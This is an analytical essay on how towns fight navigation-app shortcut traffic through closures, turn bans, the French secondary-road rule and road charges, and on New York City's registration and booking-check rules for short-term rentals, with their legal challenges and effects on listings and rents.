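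If the apps were already using both streets, the first street starts with about 163 cars and the second with about 113, and every trip takes 17¼ minutes. Closing the first street still leaves 167 cars on the second, but that is only 54 more than before. The other 108 or so displaced cars return to the highway, and every trip takes 65 seconds longer. So a closure shifts less of the harm to the neighboring street when that street is already busy. The threshold for *c* is still 10, because each car that returns to the highway adds a hundredth of a minute to all thousand trips.

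The council that votes on the closure, however, answers to its own residents, who are rid of every outside car and can still use the streets themselves, so the closure looks worthwhile at almost any value of *c*. The next town then has the same reason to close its street. Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner whom Sklar quotes, worried that this would happen if every town could decide whom to let through. In the example, once both towns have closed their streets, all thousand cars are back on the highway and each trip takes 20 minutes, as it did before the app. That is the right outcome if *c* is above 10, but neither council has to consider whether *c* is that high before closing its street.

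### Turn bans and slower streets

Fremont, a Californian city on the commuter route into Silicon Valley, took the less drastic step of banning certain turns at six places at certain times of day. Message boards read "Turn Restrictions Ahead. Don't Trust Your Apps." California's vehicle code lets cities ban turns at intersections on their own roads. Police only need to see the turn to enforce such a ban, so they don't have to ask where a driver lives or is going. Residents usually have to obey it too, which inconveniences them but makes it harder for outsiders to call the rule discriminatory.

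Fremont's public works director, Hans Larsen, told Government Technology that the bans, together with police enforcement, had reduced through traffic by 70% to 90%. That is the city's own figure, and it covers the neighborhoods behind the six turns. Many drivers still left the freeway but stayed on Fremont's main streets, which shifted part of the problem there. Businesses on those streets had been complaining that customers couldn't reach them.

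Unlike Leonia, Fremont then had good reason to deal with the displaced cars. It changed the timing of its traffic lights to slow traffic on its main streets, so that leaving the freeway no longer saved time. Larsen estimated that this cut traffic there by about 50%. The city also got the state's transportation agency to install ramp meters, which are traffic lights that let cars onto the freeway one at a time. Before that, drivers could leave the freeway ahead of a jam, cross Fremont and rejoin without waiting. The meters took about six months to arrange.

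Slowing traffic on a street gives finer control over how many drivers use it than closing the street does. In the example, adding three minutes to the side street (17 + *n*/50) would halve its traffic to 100 cars, and adding six would empty it. Speed humps and four-way stops add this kind of delay, and Rosa suggested both to Leonia, along with one-way streets. She thought the borough preferred closures because they didn't inconvenience its own residents. That seems right, since speed humps also slow residents and ambulances.

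According to the state's argument in the Rosa case, New Jersey towns may change speed limits without the commissioner's approval. A stop sign within 500 feet of Grand Avenue would have needed approval, but Leonia could have slowed traffic in most of the town without it. A lower limit does little if drivers ignore it, because the app will still measure fast traffic on the street. Sklar quotes Leonia's police chief as saying that the town had already tried temporary barriers without success and that only a complete closure would work.

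In October 2026, New York City finished installing plastic bollards at two intersections in north Brooklyn to force drivers to turn off Driggs Avenue, which they had been using to get around gridlock. Quigley (2026), in *North Brooklyn street redesign paves the way for NYC's 'low-traffic neighborhood' plan*, reports that cars soon smashed the bollards. The city replaced them, and neighbors added concrete planters. A barrier can restrict drivers at any hour without an officer, but it has to be heavier than plastic.

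The cheapest measure is a sign that nobody enforces. Los Altos Hills, another Californian town, asked Waze to remove three roads from its map, and Waze refused. In May 2017 the town put up "No Thru Traffic" signs there. Waze then stopped sending drivers down the roads, according to the town's manager, and the town did not pursue anyone who ignored the signs (Brasuell, 2017, *Cities Seeking New Weapons in the Battle Against Waze-Induced Traffic*). Officials in Georgia, Alabama and Maryland had rejected the same idea, some because they doubted that such signs were lawful or enforceable. Medford, outside Boston, has also tried restrictions of this kind, according to Sklar.

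Los Altos Hills and Leonia both used signs to change the routes that navigation apps suggested, which in turn changed the traffic. The signs cost a town little and inconvenience few visitors, as long as the wording doesn't frighten them. But they work only if the company behind the app is willing to treat a legally doubtful sign as law.

### Tyrol's bans on leaving the motorway

In June 2019 the Austrian province of Tyrol, which lies on the main holiday route from Germany to Italy, began to ban through traffic from the local roads beyond certain motorway exits. The exits stay open, and anyone whose trip starts or ends locally may use them. According to Stol.it's *Nordtirol will Navi-Ausweicher unterbinden*, the government acted because detouring cars had blocked villages around Innsbruck and mayors reported that rescue vehicles sometimes couldn't get through.

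The Austrian bans have a much firmer legal basis than Leonia's. Section 43 of Austria's road traffic act, which Jusline quotes in a case about a different ban, lets the authorities restrict traffic on particular roads to protect the population or the environment, or for other important reasons. The province imposed the bans for its villages, so there was no dispute between a small town and the state above it.

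Tyrol also used police to enforce its driving bans. In the first summer, pairs of officers stood at ten points around Innsbruck at weekends, according to Stol.it's *Fahrverbote im Bundesland Tirol*. Stol.it's *Fahrverbote in Nordtirol* reported that they had turned back about 27,000 vehicles by the end of the season. By April 2026 there were about 40 bans. A speaker in the upper house of the Austrian Parliament (2026) said that more than 1.1 million vehicles had been turned back in a little over a year, including 175,000 in the Ausserfern district. Many drivers were still trying to use the restricted roads after seven years, though the increase comes partly from more bans over longer seasons, so it doesn't show that drivers were becoming less obedient.

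Most of the drivers turned back are holidaymakers, who have to return to the jam. The official notice for the Innsbruck area, Land Tirol's *Verkehrsbeschränkende Maßnahmen an starken Reisetagen im Großraum Innsbruck / Wipptal*, marks closed roads according to whether drivers are heading for Italy or Germany. In 2019 the closures caused fury in Bavaria, where many of these drivers come from or pass through, and its premier called for a lawsuit. Six years later the Bavarian district of Rosenheim banned the same kind of detour at ten exits, according to Stol.it's *Nordtirol sperrt Auto-Schleichwege für Winterurlauber*.

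The provincial government acknowledges that a traffic measure can create new detour routes, which then need further bans (Land Tirol, 2026). It also uses traffic lights to limit how many cars per hour can enter a stretch of main road, and in 2026 it cut the limit at Reutte from 1,100 to 1,000 to prevent jams farther along. A province can respond as traffic moves from one village to the next because it is responsible for all of them.

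Driving bans are weaker when drivers' navigation systems don't show them. In March 2026 a member of the Austrian Parliament (2026) said that drivers simply ignore such bans, and another complained that tourists get annoyed when the device contradicts the signs. Both supported a bill to get the bans into navigation systems. Tyrol's police had turned back more than a million vehicles one at a time, while in Leonia the side streets disappeared from the apps on the first day and the police apparently never had to fine anyone.

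## Getting navigation companies to change their routes

Navigation companies can keep cars off a street by changing their routes, without anyone having to turn drivers back in person. In Leonia and Los Altos Hills, the apps changed their routes after the towns put up signs. Residents who can't get their town to act have sometimes tried to mislead the apps instead.

### False accident reports

Waze uses drivers' reports of accidents, roadworks and speed traps to choose routes. When nearby repairs sent traffic down Timothy Connor's street in Takoma Park, Maryland, he began posting a false wreck or speed trap there every rush hour, according to *Waze vs. Residential Neighborhoods* (Brasuell, 2016). The American Genius reports that this worked for about two weeks, until Waze noticed and removed him from the app.

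False reports of wrecks are easy to expose, because the app also measures how fast its users' phones are moving. If thirty cars have just passed a supposed wreck at normal speed, there is no wreck. In 2020, according to City Monitor, a German artist faked the speeds too by pulling 99 smartphones in a handcart, which made Google Maps show a traffic jam. Few residents could do that every morning, and if they did, the cars would go down another street, where the neighbors would have no public decision to challenge.

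### Asking for a street to be removed

Volunteers maintain much of Waze's map. They class each road as a freeway, major highway, minor highway, primary street or street, and the software uses these classes and measured speeds to choose routes. So people who ask for a change often end up on a volunteers' forum. In *Request for help*, a resident of Lithia Springs, Georgia, asked Waze to mark Beechwood Drive as closed to through traffic or to give it a lower priority. The resident was told that Waze can't restrict traffic where the law doesn't, and was advised to try the local government.

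In *Town Request for Scheduled Daily Road Restrictions*, volunteer map editors told someone researching for a town in southern Rhode Island that they would map a "no thru traffic" rule if the town put up an enforceable black-and-white sign listing the hours and sent a photo. A yellow advisory sign would not be enough. Otherwise, they suggested speed humps, since the app drops a shortcut once it is slower than the main road. One editor added that the software limits what volunteers can do for whole neighborhoods.

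This policy makes sense because if residents could take their own street off the map by asking, most would, and the remaining streets would get all the traffic. Requiring a legal restriction also makes a public body responsible for it, and an outsider can sue that body, as Rosa sued Leonia. The drawback is that any legally open street counts as suitable for anyone, even if it runs past a primary school. A Waze spokesman told The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, that public roads are open to everybody, and that the app reflects a change in a road's status within days.

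Requests to change routes do better when the map contains errors. Rungis, a town of about 5,600 people outside Paris with an enormous wholesale food market, had a crossroads that jammed every morning. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets* describes how the mayor called Christophe Lautier, a volunteer who handles Waze's contacts with French authorities. They found that Waze had misclassified some streets and had not accounted for a new bypass. Six months later, a councilor said that some residents and shopkeepers had noticed an improvement, while others had not.

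Other French towns had less success. The mayor of Tremuson, a town of fewer than 2,200 people beside a busy expressway in Brittany, told AlgorithmWatch that his office had tried and failed to reach the app companies. The mayor of Lieusaint, near Paris, asked Waze to mark streets with schools. He told The Connexion that Waze had agreed but that he didn't know whether it had done so. Even in Paris, correcting the apps' maps could require a workaround. Ville de Paris' guide *Comment mettre à jour (rapidement) les données des applications GPS* (2021) explains that to report a street as reserved for local access on Google Maps, users must choose "other" on the error form and describe the situation in words.

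### Southern Shores

Southern Shores, a town on the Outer Banks of North Carolina, bypassed the volunteers. Up to 50,000 holidaymakers a week stay in Corolla, farther up the coast, and drive through the town to get there, according to The Coastland Times' *Southern Shores assesses traffic* (2022). The town had tried barricades and closed streets. It had also repeatedly banned left turns at one junction since 2018, according to OBX Today's *Southern Shores alters weekend left turn ban schedule at Dogwood Trail*. Town staff concluded that measures that reduced traffic on one street increased it on another. The barricades also led to confrontations with drivers and residents, according to Stumpf (2023), in *Communities Are Telling Waze To Stop Sending Traffic Through Them*.

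In May 2023 the council passed a resolution to send to the navigation companies. It was against through traffic on all local streets in summer, from Memorial Day to Labor Day. The council had passed a similar resolution about ten years before. The Coastland Times' *Southern Shores asks Waze for help with cut-through traffic problems* (2023) reports that this time the mayor, Elizabeth Morey, and two colleagues had first held a video call with two Waze employees. Morey said the employees had assured them that the app would stop showing drivers a faster way through the town's streets once the town adopted the resolution.

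The call probably mattered more than the resolution. Volunteer editors would find it hard to carry out a request that covers every local street in a town, and Southern Shores seems to have got its way without the enforceable signs that the editors asked of the Rhode Island town. But the only evidence of the agreement is the mayor's account, and Waze could reverse its decision without breaking any rule. The shortcuts are also described online for tourists, as Stumpf points out, so some drivers will find them without an app.

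Morey said that cutting through the town isn't faster. Even if that is true, the agreement could still make drivers' trips longer. In the example of the highway and the side street, both routes take 18 minutes once 200 cars have turned off, so a driver saves no time by choosing the street. But if all 200 went back to the highway, everyone's trip would take 20 minutes.

### Trading data with the company

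Waze also offers cities an exchange called Waze for Cities, formerly the Connected Citizens Program. The city reports events and roadworks in advance and in return gets data on average speeds, accidents and potholes. Lautier, who supports the program, did not list the number of drivers the app had sent down a particular street, which a town would need to prove its case.

Fremont joined the data exchange and was disappointed. Ackermann and colleagues report that it did little to curb through traffic, and that the apps stopped sending drivers into residential streets only when the city's turn bans and slower traffic lights took effect. The exchange gives the company a more accurate map but doesn't require it to treat any street differently. Small towns may also get less out of the data. The Rungis councilor thought the program must work better for bigger cities, because a town like his can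 rarely spare an employee for it, even part-time.

Some of Fremont's through traffic moved to other local streets as the apps adjusted to the city's restrictions. The city then stopped adding restrictions one neighborhood at a time and tried to form a coalition of Bay Area governments to ask California to ban apps from routing outsiders onto residential streets.

### The French rule on secondary roads

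France already has a national rule of this kind. Article 122 of its climate law of August 22, 2021 added article L.1115-8-1 to the transport code, which gives navigation services four duties. Services must show the restrictions in low-emission zones and rank suggested routes by environmental impact. Services for trucks must include all truck restrictions. The fourth duty, the one relevant to shortcuts, is not to encourage "mass use" of secondary roads to relieve roads built for heavy traffic.

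Decree 2022-1119 of August 3, 2022 sets out how that ban works. The authority that regulates traffic on a road, often the mayor, may class the road as secondary, meaning it is not intended for heavy through traffic. If the area has a mobility plan (a local transport strategy), the decision must fit within it. The classification goes into BD TOPO, a national map database run by the mapping institute IGN, and navigation services must continuously take these classifications into account.

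This has large advantages for the town over closing a street. The road stays open to everyone, so shops don't lose customers and police don't have to ask drivers where they are going. A single database also saves each town from negotiating with every app, and each company from checking with every town. Because the rule applies to all the services, a company that obeys it doesn't lose drivers to a rival that keeps offering the shortcut.

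The decree's wording is much weaker than the procedure. *Circulation routière sur les territoires et assistants de navigation*, a question that National Assembly member Potier put to the government in May 2023, quotes the key sentence, which says that services "s'efforcent" (strive) to propose a route that avoids mass use of secondary roads. French law distinguishes a duty to make an effort from a duty to achieve a result. If the decree creates only the first, heavy traffic through a village does not prove a breach. The village would have to show that the company didn't try hard enough, without being able to see how the routing software works.

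"Mass use" is also hard to pin on any one company, because it refers to the combined traffic from all of them. Suppose 600 cars an hour pass through a village. Google Maps sent 200, Waze 150 and Apple 100, and the other 150 drivers already knew the way. Each company can say that its own share is modest. A number would help, such as a limit on the cars per hour that all services together may send, but the companies would have to pool their figures or the state would have to collect them.

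The duty also lapses when the main network has closed roads, lanes, bridges or tunnels, accidents, roadworks, temporary traffic measures, or weather that affects the road surface or visibility. Ordinary congestion is not an exception, so the decree does cover the daily rush hour. It would apply in Tremuson, where the mayor says the apps send drivers through the center as soon as the expressway slows down, and sometimes before. But it doesn't protect villages after a crash on the main network, when they are likely to get the most traffic. Some exception is necessary because the cars have to go somewhere, but the decree could have capped the number sent down each road instead of lifting the duty altogether.

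A mayor who can class a road as secondary has some of the same temptation as Leonia's council. If every village beside an expressway classes its roads as secondary, all the cars stay on the expressway, whether or not that is best overall. Where a mobility plan covers several towns, it could prevent this. According to AlgorithmWatch, the sociologist Antoine Courmont found that some French towns already worry that drastic changes to their own traffic plans would affect neighboring towns.

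### What France has done since

Nine months after the decree, Potier complained that a lot of freight traffic was still using secondary roads, and asked how the government would make the rule effective. The government replied in October 2023 that IGN was working on an online service that would let local authorities edit the database. The reply did not mention any penalty for navigation companies that ignore a classification, or give an example of a road where the apps had changed their routes.

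The government promised slightly more for trucks. Since March 2023, route planners made for trucks have had to include truck restrictions, which authorities enter in a separate database called DiaLog. In an earlier question, *Procédure pour modifier les itinéraires des assistants de navigation (GPS)*, Bazin had said that mayors found it complicated to get such restrictions onto the companies' maps, and that the companies didn't always act on requests. Authorities were now to see which restrictions the services had included and, after a waiting period that the government had yet to set, report omissions. DiaLog was still under development that October. The requirement also doesn't help truck drivers who use an app made for cars. Waze serves only passenger vehicles, as its volunteer told the Rhode Island town, so it has no way to mark a road as closed to trucks.

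A second set of rules comes from the EU, where a 2022 regulation requires companies that provide live traffic information to include official traffic plans and restrictions in their services, at no extra cost to the driver, if the authorities have published them through a national data portal. This is a firmer duty than to "strive", but it concerns formal plans and restrictions, so a town again has to adopt one first. In 2025 France gave its transport regulator the job of checking compliance, which includes the power to demand a declaration from each company and verify it.

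*Consultation publique relative à la mise en œuvre de la réglementation* (Autorité de régulation des transports, 2026) shows that in June 2026 the government had not yet issued the decree that sets the conditions for the checks. The regulator was asking companies whether they already included the official data and, if not, why. Authorities have until the end of 2028 to digitise new traffic plans, but the requirement covers only the main European road network, motorways and busy city roads, which leaves out most villages that suffer from shortcuts.

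The state also still lacked the road database it wanted. A January 2026 report by government inspectors, *Impacts du développement du numérique et de ses usages* (Baccaïni, Serne and Taillé-Rousseau, 2026), found that the state's work on digital mobility was poorly coordinated and had no real strategy. It recommended that the state and local authorities use IGN's tools to build and update a shared, publicly controlled road database.

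Meanwhile, towns have kept taking their own measures against through traffic. The Connexion reports that Valence has put a barrier across a country road at weekends and on holidays from April to September, because Waze and Google Maps often suggested it. Bègles, near Bordeaux, created new one-way streets and cut traffic by 16%, or 2,700 vehicles a day. Lieusaint installed traffic lights that work only in the morning rush hour, when a sensor detects enough cars. The lights reduce the six minutes that drivers had been saving by crossing the town.

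### Google's trial of altered routes

After Google's 2026 trial in ten US cities, a navigation company would find it hard to argue that it only advises one driver at a time and can't control how many end up on a road.

Arora and Kreidieh explain that on alternate days of the six-month trial, the software treated the congested segments as slower than they were, so it ranked a route around them above one through them if the two took about as long and used similar kinds of road.

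Everybody in a city got the same version of the software on the same day. If Google had instead changed the routes of a random half of the drivers, the other half would also have benefited from the emptier highway, so comparing the two groups would have missed much of the benefit. Comparing whole days avoids this problem, but drivers who liked a new route may have kept using it the next day, which would make the measured effect too small.

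Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and 0.35% on all affected ones, or 0.5% at peak times. These gains were small, but they came from changing under 2% of trips and reached drivers who don't use Google Maps. Fuel consumption on the targeted segments fell by 0.5% to 1%. A theoretical study ten years earlier, Çolak, Lima and González's *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, had similarly found that central routing could save a lot of travel time even if it gave only moderate weight to the common good.

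In the example of the highway and the side street, suppose the app adds a penalty of two imaginary minutes to the highway's travel time. Drivers then turn off until 14 + *n*/50 equals 12 + (1000 − *n*)/100, which puts 267 cars on the street. This is the best split for drivers as a whole, but it gives the residents a third more cars than before.

Google's trial was probably better for residents than that, because it favored alternatives of a similar road type, and in Atlanta the diverted cars spread thinly over many segments. But speed and fuel use don't fully measure the effect on residents, who care how many cars pass and how dangerous they are. Faster traffic may be worse for somebody trying to cross the road. In the UK, a mile driven on a minor road is 17% more likely to kill or seriously injure a pedestrian than a mile on a major one, according to City Monitor. Google calculated the change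 in traffic on individual segments in Atlanta, so it could presumably also report how many of the extra cars used residential streets.

The same software could protect those streets. Adding a three-minute penalty to the side street when the software compares routes would halve the street's traffic to 100 cars and, unlike speed humps, would not slow down ambulances. But the side street would then actually take 16 minutes and the highway 19, and drivers who noticed would ignore the advice or switch to an app without the penalty. A company that added the penalty alone would give its customers worse service, which is a strong argument for a rule that binds every company.

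### Charging for local streets

A charge closes that gap by making drivers pay for the three minutes they save. *Spatio-temporal Road Charge*, a policy brief from the University of California's Institute of Transportation Studies, proposes a charge that varies by place and time to relieve congestion on local streets. If drivers in the example value their time at $15 an hour, three minutes are worth 75 cents to them. With 100 cars on the street and a 75-cent charge, the 16-minute street route is as good as the 19-minute highway route, so nobody wants to switch.

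Whether 75 cents is the right charge depends on *c*, the harm that each passing car does to residents, measured in minutes of a driver's time. With 100 cars on the street, one more adds a fiftieth of a minute to each of their trips, or 2 minutes in all. It also saves the 900 drivers on the highway a hundredth of a minute each, or 9 minutes in all. If *c* is 10, the car's net harm to everyone else is 2 + 10 − 9 = 3 minutes, which matches the 75-cent charge. For other values of *c*, the best charge is *c*/2 − 2 minutes, up to 6 minutes, which is enough to empty the street. The best charge is zero at *c* = 4 and negative below that, meaning drivers should be paid to leave the highway. At *c* = 0 it is minus 2 minutes, equivalent to the app's imaginary 2-minute penalty on the highway.

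Unlike a change in the app, a charge also affects drivers who already know the shortcut. It gives companies a reason to cooperate, since customers would be angry at an app that sent them down a charged street without warning. The money could go to the residents, but 100 cars at 75 cents each bring in only $75 a morning, and cameras on every side street might well cost more than that. A town would probably also need a state law, since a toll restricts the use of public streets just as Leonia's closures did.

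A 75-cent charge will mostly deter low-income drivers, whereas a closure treats drivers from the next town alike, whatever their income. A town could give low-income drivers a discount, but it would then have to know who is driving, and a record of who drove down which street and when would be sensitive.

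## Registering short-term rentals and blocking unregistered bookings

Hosts who want to rent apartments to tourists usually need a platform to find guests and handle payment, so cities can forbid the platform to take the booking. Towns can't stop shortcut traffic in the same way, because drivers who know a shortcut don't need an app to use it. New York adopted this approach only after years of pursuing hosts one at a time.

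### Why fining hosts rarely works

Suppose an owner earns $2,000 a month more by illegally renting to tourists than by renting to a tenant, and the city catches 2% of such owners each month. The fine must then exceed $100,000 (2,000/0.02) to outweigh the extra income on average. Also forcing the owners to stop doesn't lower this threshold, because at a fine of $100,000 the expected fines already cancel out the future extra income they would lose. Cautious owners would stop at a lower fine, but a landlord with ten apartments can treat the fines as a business expense.

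The 2% figure is too high for New York. The city's Office of Special Enforcement used to rely mostly on complaints and inspections. According to the New York County Supreme Court's *Airbnb, Inc. v New York City Mayor's Off. of Special Enforcement* (2023), the office said it had received 11,934 complaints between 2017 and 2021, about 200 a month, and that Airbnb alone had 43,000 illegal listings in 2018. Even if every complaint had exposed a different host, the city would have caught about half a percent of illegal hosts each month, and only a fine above $400,000 would have deterred the rest.

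New York City Council's *Local Law 18* (2022) sets a far lower maximum fine for renting out an unregistered home: $5,000 or three times the rental's revenue, whichever is less, for each violation. To deter the owner in the example with a single $5,000 fine, the city would have to catch 40% of such owners every month. The city can charge one owner with many violations, but only after it finds the owner.

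A *gatekeeper rule* makes the platform check a user or firm before serving it, and small fines can be enough to enforce it. Under Local Law 18, the city can fine a platform up to $1,500 for each booking on which it takes a fee without checking the host's registration, or up to three times the fee if the platform can show how much the fee was. At three times the fee, a platform that ignores the rule loses money once the city detects more than a third of such bookings. The city can realistically detect that many without sending officials to visit homes, because the platform has to send it a monthly record of its bookings with proof of each check.

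### How Local Law 18 works

Local Law 18 mostly enforces much older rules. Since the late 1960s, New York has allowed stays of under 30 days in homes only for up to two guests, and only if a permanent occupant is staying there too, according to the New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host*. A 2010 state law also banned such stays in most apartments unless a permanent resident remains there. Nightly rentals of whole apartments while the owner is away, which many visitors look for on Airbnb, were therefore already illegal in most of the city.

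The council passed Local Law 18 in December 2021. Hosts could register from March 2023, and platforms had to start checking registrations that September. Only individuals, not companies, can register, and only for their permanent home. A tenant must certify that the lease doesn't forbid it. The city refuses to register rent-regulated apartments, public housing, homes with uncorrected violations that endanger occupants, and homes in any building whose owner has put it on a list of prohibited buildings. It also tells the building's owner about every application.

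Applicants must give the web address of each existing listing. Officials then check that the listing offers a stay with the host present, isn't for the entire home and accepts no more than two guests, according to the New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *Registration and Listing Data*. The rules also ban locks on bedroom doors, which was one of Airbnb's complaints in court.

Before taking a fee for a stay of under 30 days, a platform must send the city's electronic system the registration number, the host's full legal name, the address and the listing's web address. If they all match a valid registration, the system returns a confirmation number. For hotels and other buildings approved for short stays, the platform only has to check that the building is on a separate list. The platform must check again if it learns that any of the details have changed.

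Local Law 18 bars platforms from earning money on unregistered homes but not from displaying them. That distinction comes from a decade of lawsuits.

### The lawsuits over platforms' duties

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops states and cities from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, so a city that ordered Airbnb to take down listings would probably violate it. Santa Monica, California, took that risk in 2015 when it banned platforms from advertising or facilitating unauthorized home rentals. Airbnb and a competitor, HomeAway, sued. They had also sued San Francisco over a similar ordinance, and settled after the city agreed to ban only the booking of unlawful rentals. Santa Monica made the same change in January 2017.

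The companies kept fighting the narrower version and lost in a federal appeals court, in the Ninth Circuit's *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019). They made two arguments under Section 230. First, they said they would have to monitor their users' listings. The judges answered that they only had to compare incoming booking requests with the city's registry. Second, the companies said they would have to remove unregistered homes, since nobody wants a website full of homes they can't book. The judges accepted that this would happen but held that it was the companies' choice, because they could obey the ordinance without changing anything a user had posted. The judges also rejected a free-speech claim, reasoning that processing a booking is business conduct. The ordinance did not cover Craigslist, which advertised the same homes without taking bookings.

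Goldman (2019), in *Ninth Circuit Chunks Another Section 230 Ruling*, called the result "lousy". He argued that a ban on bookings in practice also bans listings, because a platform that advertises homes it won't book could face false advertising claims. He also warned that cities could now make eBay or Amazon check every seller's business license, and that the burden would keep new competitors out.

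Goldman is right that the distinction between booking and listing is slight, and cities rely on that because they want the listings removed. His worry about competitors depends on how cities build their registries. A platform can query one electronic system cheaply, but checking hundreds of incompatible ones would cost a small company far more per booking than it would cost Airbnb. The judges acknowledged the burden but thought online companies should follow local rules as other businesses do.

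Other governments have since adopted the idea. In August 2026, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana upheld a New Orleans ordinance that stops platforms from processing unlicensed rentals (Fifth Circuit, 2026). New York State now forbids platforms to take fees for unregistered homes in any county that has set up a registry, according to the text of the law on FindLaw.

In 2018 New York City passed a law requiring every platform to report each month on all its short-term rentals, including the host's name, address, phone number and email, the number of nights and the fees. Engelmayer (2019), in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.*, blocked the law shortly before it was due to take effect. He found that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. He compared it to an identical subpoena sent to every booking service each month "into perpetuity", whether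 or not anyone suspected a particular host (quoted in SDNY Blog). By the same logic, he thought, a city could demand every patient's medical records to look for billing fraud.

Airbnb and the city settled in 2020 on quarterly reports about fewer kinds of rentals. Williams explains in *City of New Orleans Scores Decisive Victory Against Short-Term Rental Operators* that New Orleans met the same obstacle. The trial judge there sided with Airbnb only on the monthly reports, and found that the company had an expectation of privacy in all the data except the verification code.

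Local Law 18 mostly avoids this problem. Hosts give the city their own details when they register, and the platform's monthly report contains only each listing's web address and confirmation number.

Airbnb sued New York again in 2023. It called the new rules a de facto ban and predicted that it would lose up to 95% of its net revenue from short-term rentals in the city. Its revenue there had been $85 million in 2022. The city replied that an estimated 55% of that revenue came from illegal rentals. The judge dismissed the suit that August. She had to decide only whether the rules were rational, and she thought that checking registrations made more sense than the "entirely inefficient" approach of waiting for complaints. She also held that Airbnb couldn't challenge the conditions on hosts, because it isn't a host itself.

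### What happened to the listings

Airbnb and New York City agree that listings collapsed under Local Law 18, though they disagree about almost everything else in the law. Airbnb, which wants the law loosened, puts the drop at about 92% in *New report finds NYC's short-term rental law takes toll on outer boroughs*. The Substack blog datastream, in *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?*, counted almost 13,000 Airbnb listings before the ban and around 1,600 in 2026, a fall of about 88%.

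The city, which has to defend the law, gives a much higher starting point. The New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Sheds Fresh Light on How Local Law 18* (2025) compares over 38,000 active listings on a single site in early 2023 with 3,000 registrations two years later. But listings are not the same as registrations, and the 38,000 probably include rooms and long stays that never took a home from a tenant. The blog's figure appears to cover only entire homes offered for less than 30 nights, so it is better for judging the effect on housing.

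Most of the drop must come from the checks on bookings, because illegal listings multiplied for years while the main conditions for hosts were already in force. Milder rules elsewhere have had smaller effects. *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation* (Jin, Wagman and Zhong, 2024) found that Chicago's listings fell by 16.4% relative to three other cities in the two years after it introduced registration, some limits and a tax.

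Few hosts have registered in New York. By January 15, 2024, the city had received 5,549 applications, approved 1,211, rejected 897 and sent more than half back for corrections or more information, according to Skift (2024). By September 2026 there were just over 3,500 registered hosts. About three-quarters owned their homes, and about two-thirds of the registered homes were in one- or two-family houses. The city cites these numbers as proof that the law isn't a ban. That is true for people willing to share their home with two guests, but someone who wants to rent out an apartment while on vacation can't legally do so for less than 30 days.

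Some registered hosts have gone back to illegal rentals. The New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *New York City Steps Up Enforcement of Illegal Short-Term Rental Activity* put the share of registered listings that were illegal at about 20%, mostly because hosts were advertising the entire home or accepting more than two guests. A later partial review found 27%, according to AltexSoft's *NYC Says 600 Hosts Were Warned After Listings Turned Illegal*. The share may have grown, or the reviewers may have picked more suspicious listings. Either way, the system has a gap, because the platform's confirmation that a listing belongs to a registered host remains valid if the host later changes "room for two" to "apartment for six".

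The city then has to investigate hosts one by one again. It had revoked 17 registrations by the middle of 2026. In *Mayor’s Office of Special Enforcement v. Haque, Ahmed, & Haque* (2026), a judge at OATH, the city's administrative tribunal, fined three hosts between $9,900 and $34,500 each. The work is easier than before because the office now knows the hosts' addresses and has 3,500 hosts to watch instead of tens of thousands.

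Owners can also avoid the platforms, though few could fill their apartments this way. According to the New York City Office of Special Enforcement, a landlord on the Upper West Side built his own booking website after the major sites rejected his unregistered apartments. The ban on unregistered hosts still applied to him, and the city sued.

The blog found that by January 2024, 44% of the banned listings had left Airbnb, 42% had switched to a minimum stay of 30 nights, 7% offered a private room instead and 7% still took short stays, some legally because they were in hotel-type buildings. Most did not become illegal rentals elsewhere. Local Law 18 doesn't cover stays of 30 days or more. An apartment rented to a visiting consultant for six weeks may be quieter for the neighbors, but it doesn't become any more available to a New Yorker looking for a lease.

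Some of the demand moved to New Jersey. Airbnb activity in Jersey City and Newark has risen by 241% since the ban, according to the same blog, and hosts there earn roughly $45 million more a year. Some of that growth would probably have happened without the ban.

### Homes returned and rents

*The impact of new short-term rental regulations on New York City*, from David Wachsmuth's research group at McGill University, is often cited in debates about New York's rules for its forecast that 8,700 homes would return to the market. But the forecast was for the 2018 data-sharing law that Engelmayer blocked, and it was based on the city using the data to go after commercial operators and full-time listings. It also predicted that listings would fall by only 46%, from 56,800 to 31,000.

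Local Law 18 reduced listings by a far larger percentage, but probably returned fewer homes. If every listing that left Airbnb had become an ordinary lease, about 5,700 homes (44% of 13,000) would have returned to tenants. The true number must be lower, since some owners will have kept their apartments for themselves or moved to another website. The forecast started from many more listings than there were in 2023. It also counted the homes that strong enforcement would push off Airbnb as returned to tenants, and apparently made no allowance for 30-day stays.

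Even 8,700 homes would have had little effect on rents. Under the same forecast, tenants would have saved $130 million over three years, or about $20 a year for each of New York's about 2.2 million rental homes.

The blog's own estimate is similarly small, a saving of $52 a year for the typical renter. It uses a difference-in-differences comparison of neighborhoods with many short-term listings and others in the same borough with few, adjusted for new construction. The margin of error runs from a saving of $175 to a loss of $71, so the data are consistent with no effect. They are hard to reconcile with the formula from Barron, Kung and Proserpio's national study, which predicts that a 90% drop in listings would lower rents by about 4%, or $960 a year on a $2,000-a-month apartment.

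This is partly because so many owners switched to monthly stays, and partly because of where the listings were. Listings were densest in Cambria Heights in southeast Queens, where many hosts were homeowners renting out a spare floor near the airport, so closing those listings returned few apartments to the market. As with the two side streets, the ban may also have affected the places used for comparison. If returning an apartment to the market in Midtown eases rents elsewhere in Manhattan, the estimate misses that part of the benefit. The blog also used asking rents, which move faster than the rents tenants pay.

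Independent studies of other places have had different results. In *Short-Term Rentals and Residential Rents*, Chaves Fonseca compared Santa Monica with a weighted mix of other places chosen to resemble it before its 2015 ordinance. He estimated that the ordinance had reduced the number of entire homes on Airbnb by 60% after two years, but he found no evidence that it affected rents. This is plausible because the city covers only eight square miles and its tenants can also look for homes elsewhere in the Los Angeles area.

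According to *Enhancing Regional Airbnb Trend Forecasting Using LLM-Based Embeddings* (2025), Koster and colleagues used the boundaries where rules change in the Los Angeles area to show that removing listings affected local housing costs. Chen, Wei and Xie (2019) found that rents and home values fell after a home-sharing platform changed its own policy, and attributed this to the extra homes on the market. Rules like these can probably lower rents a little where listings were dense and owners had to return to ordinary leases. Some New York neighborhoods had dense listings, but owners there did not have to return to ordinary leases.

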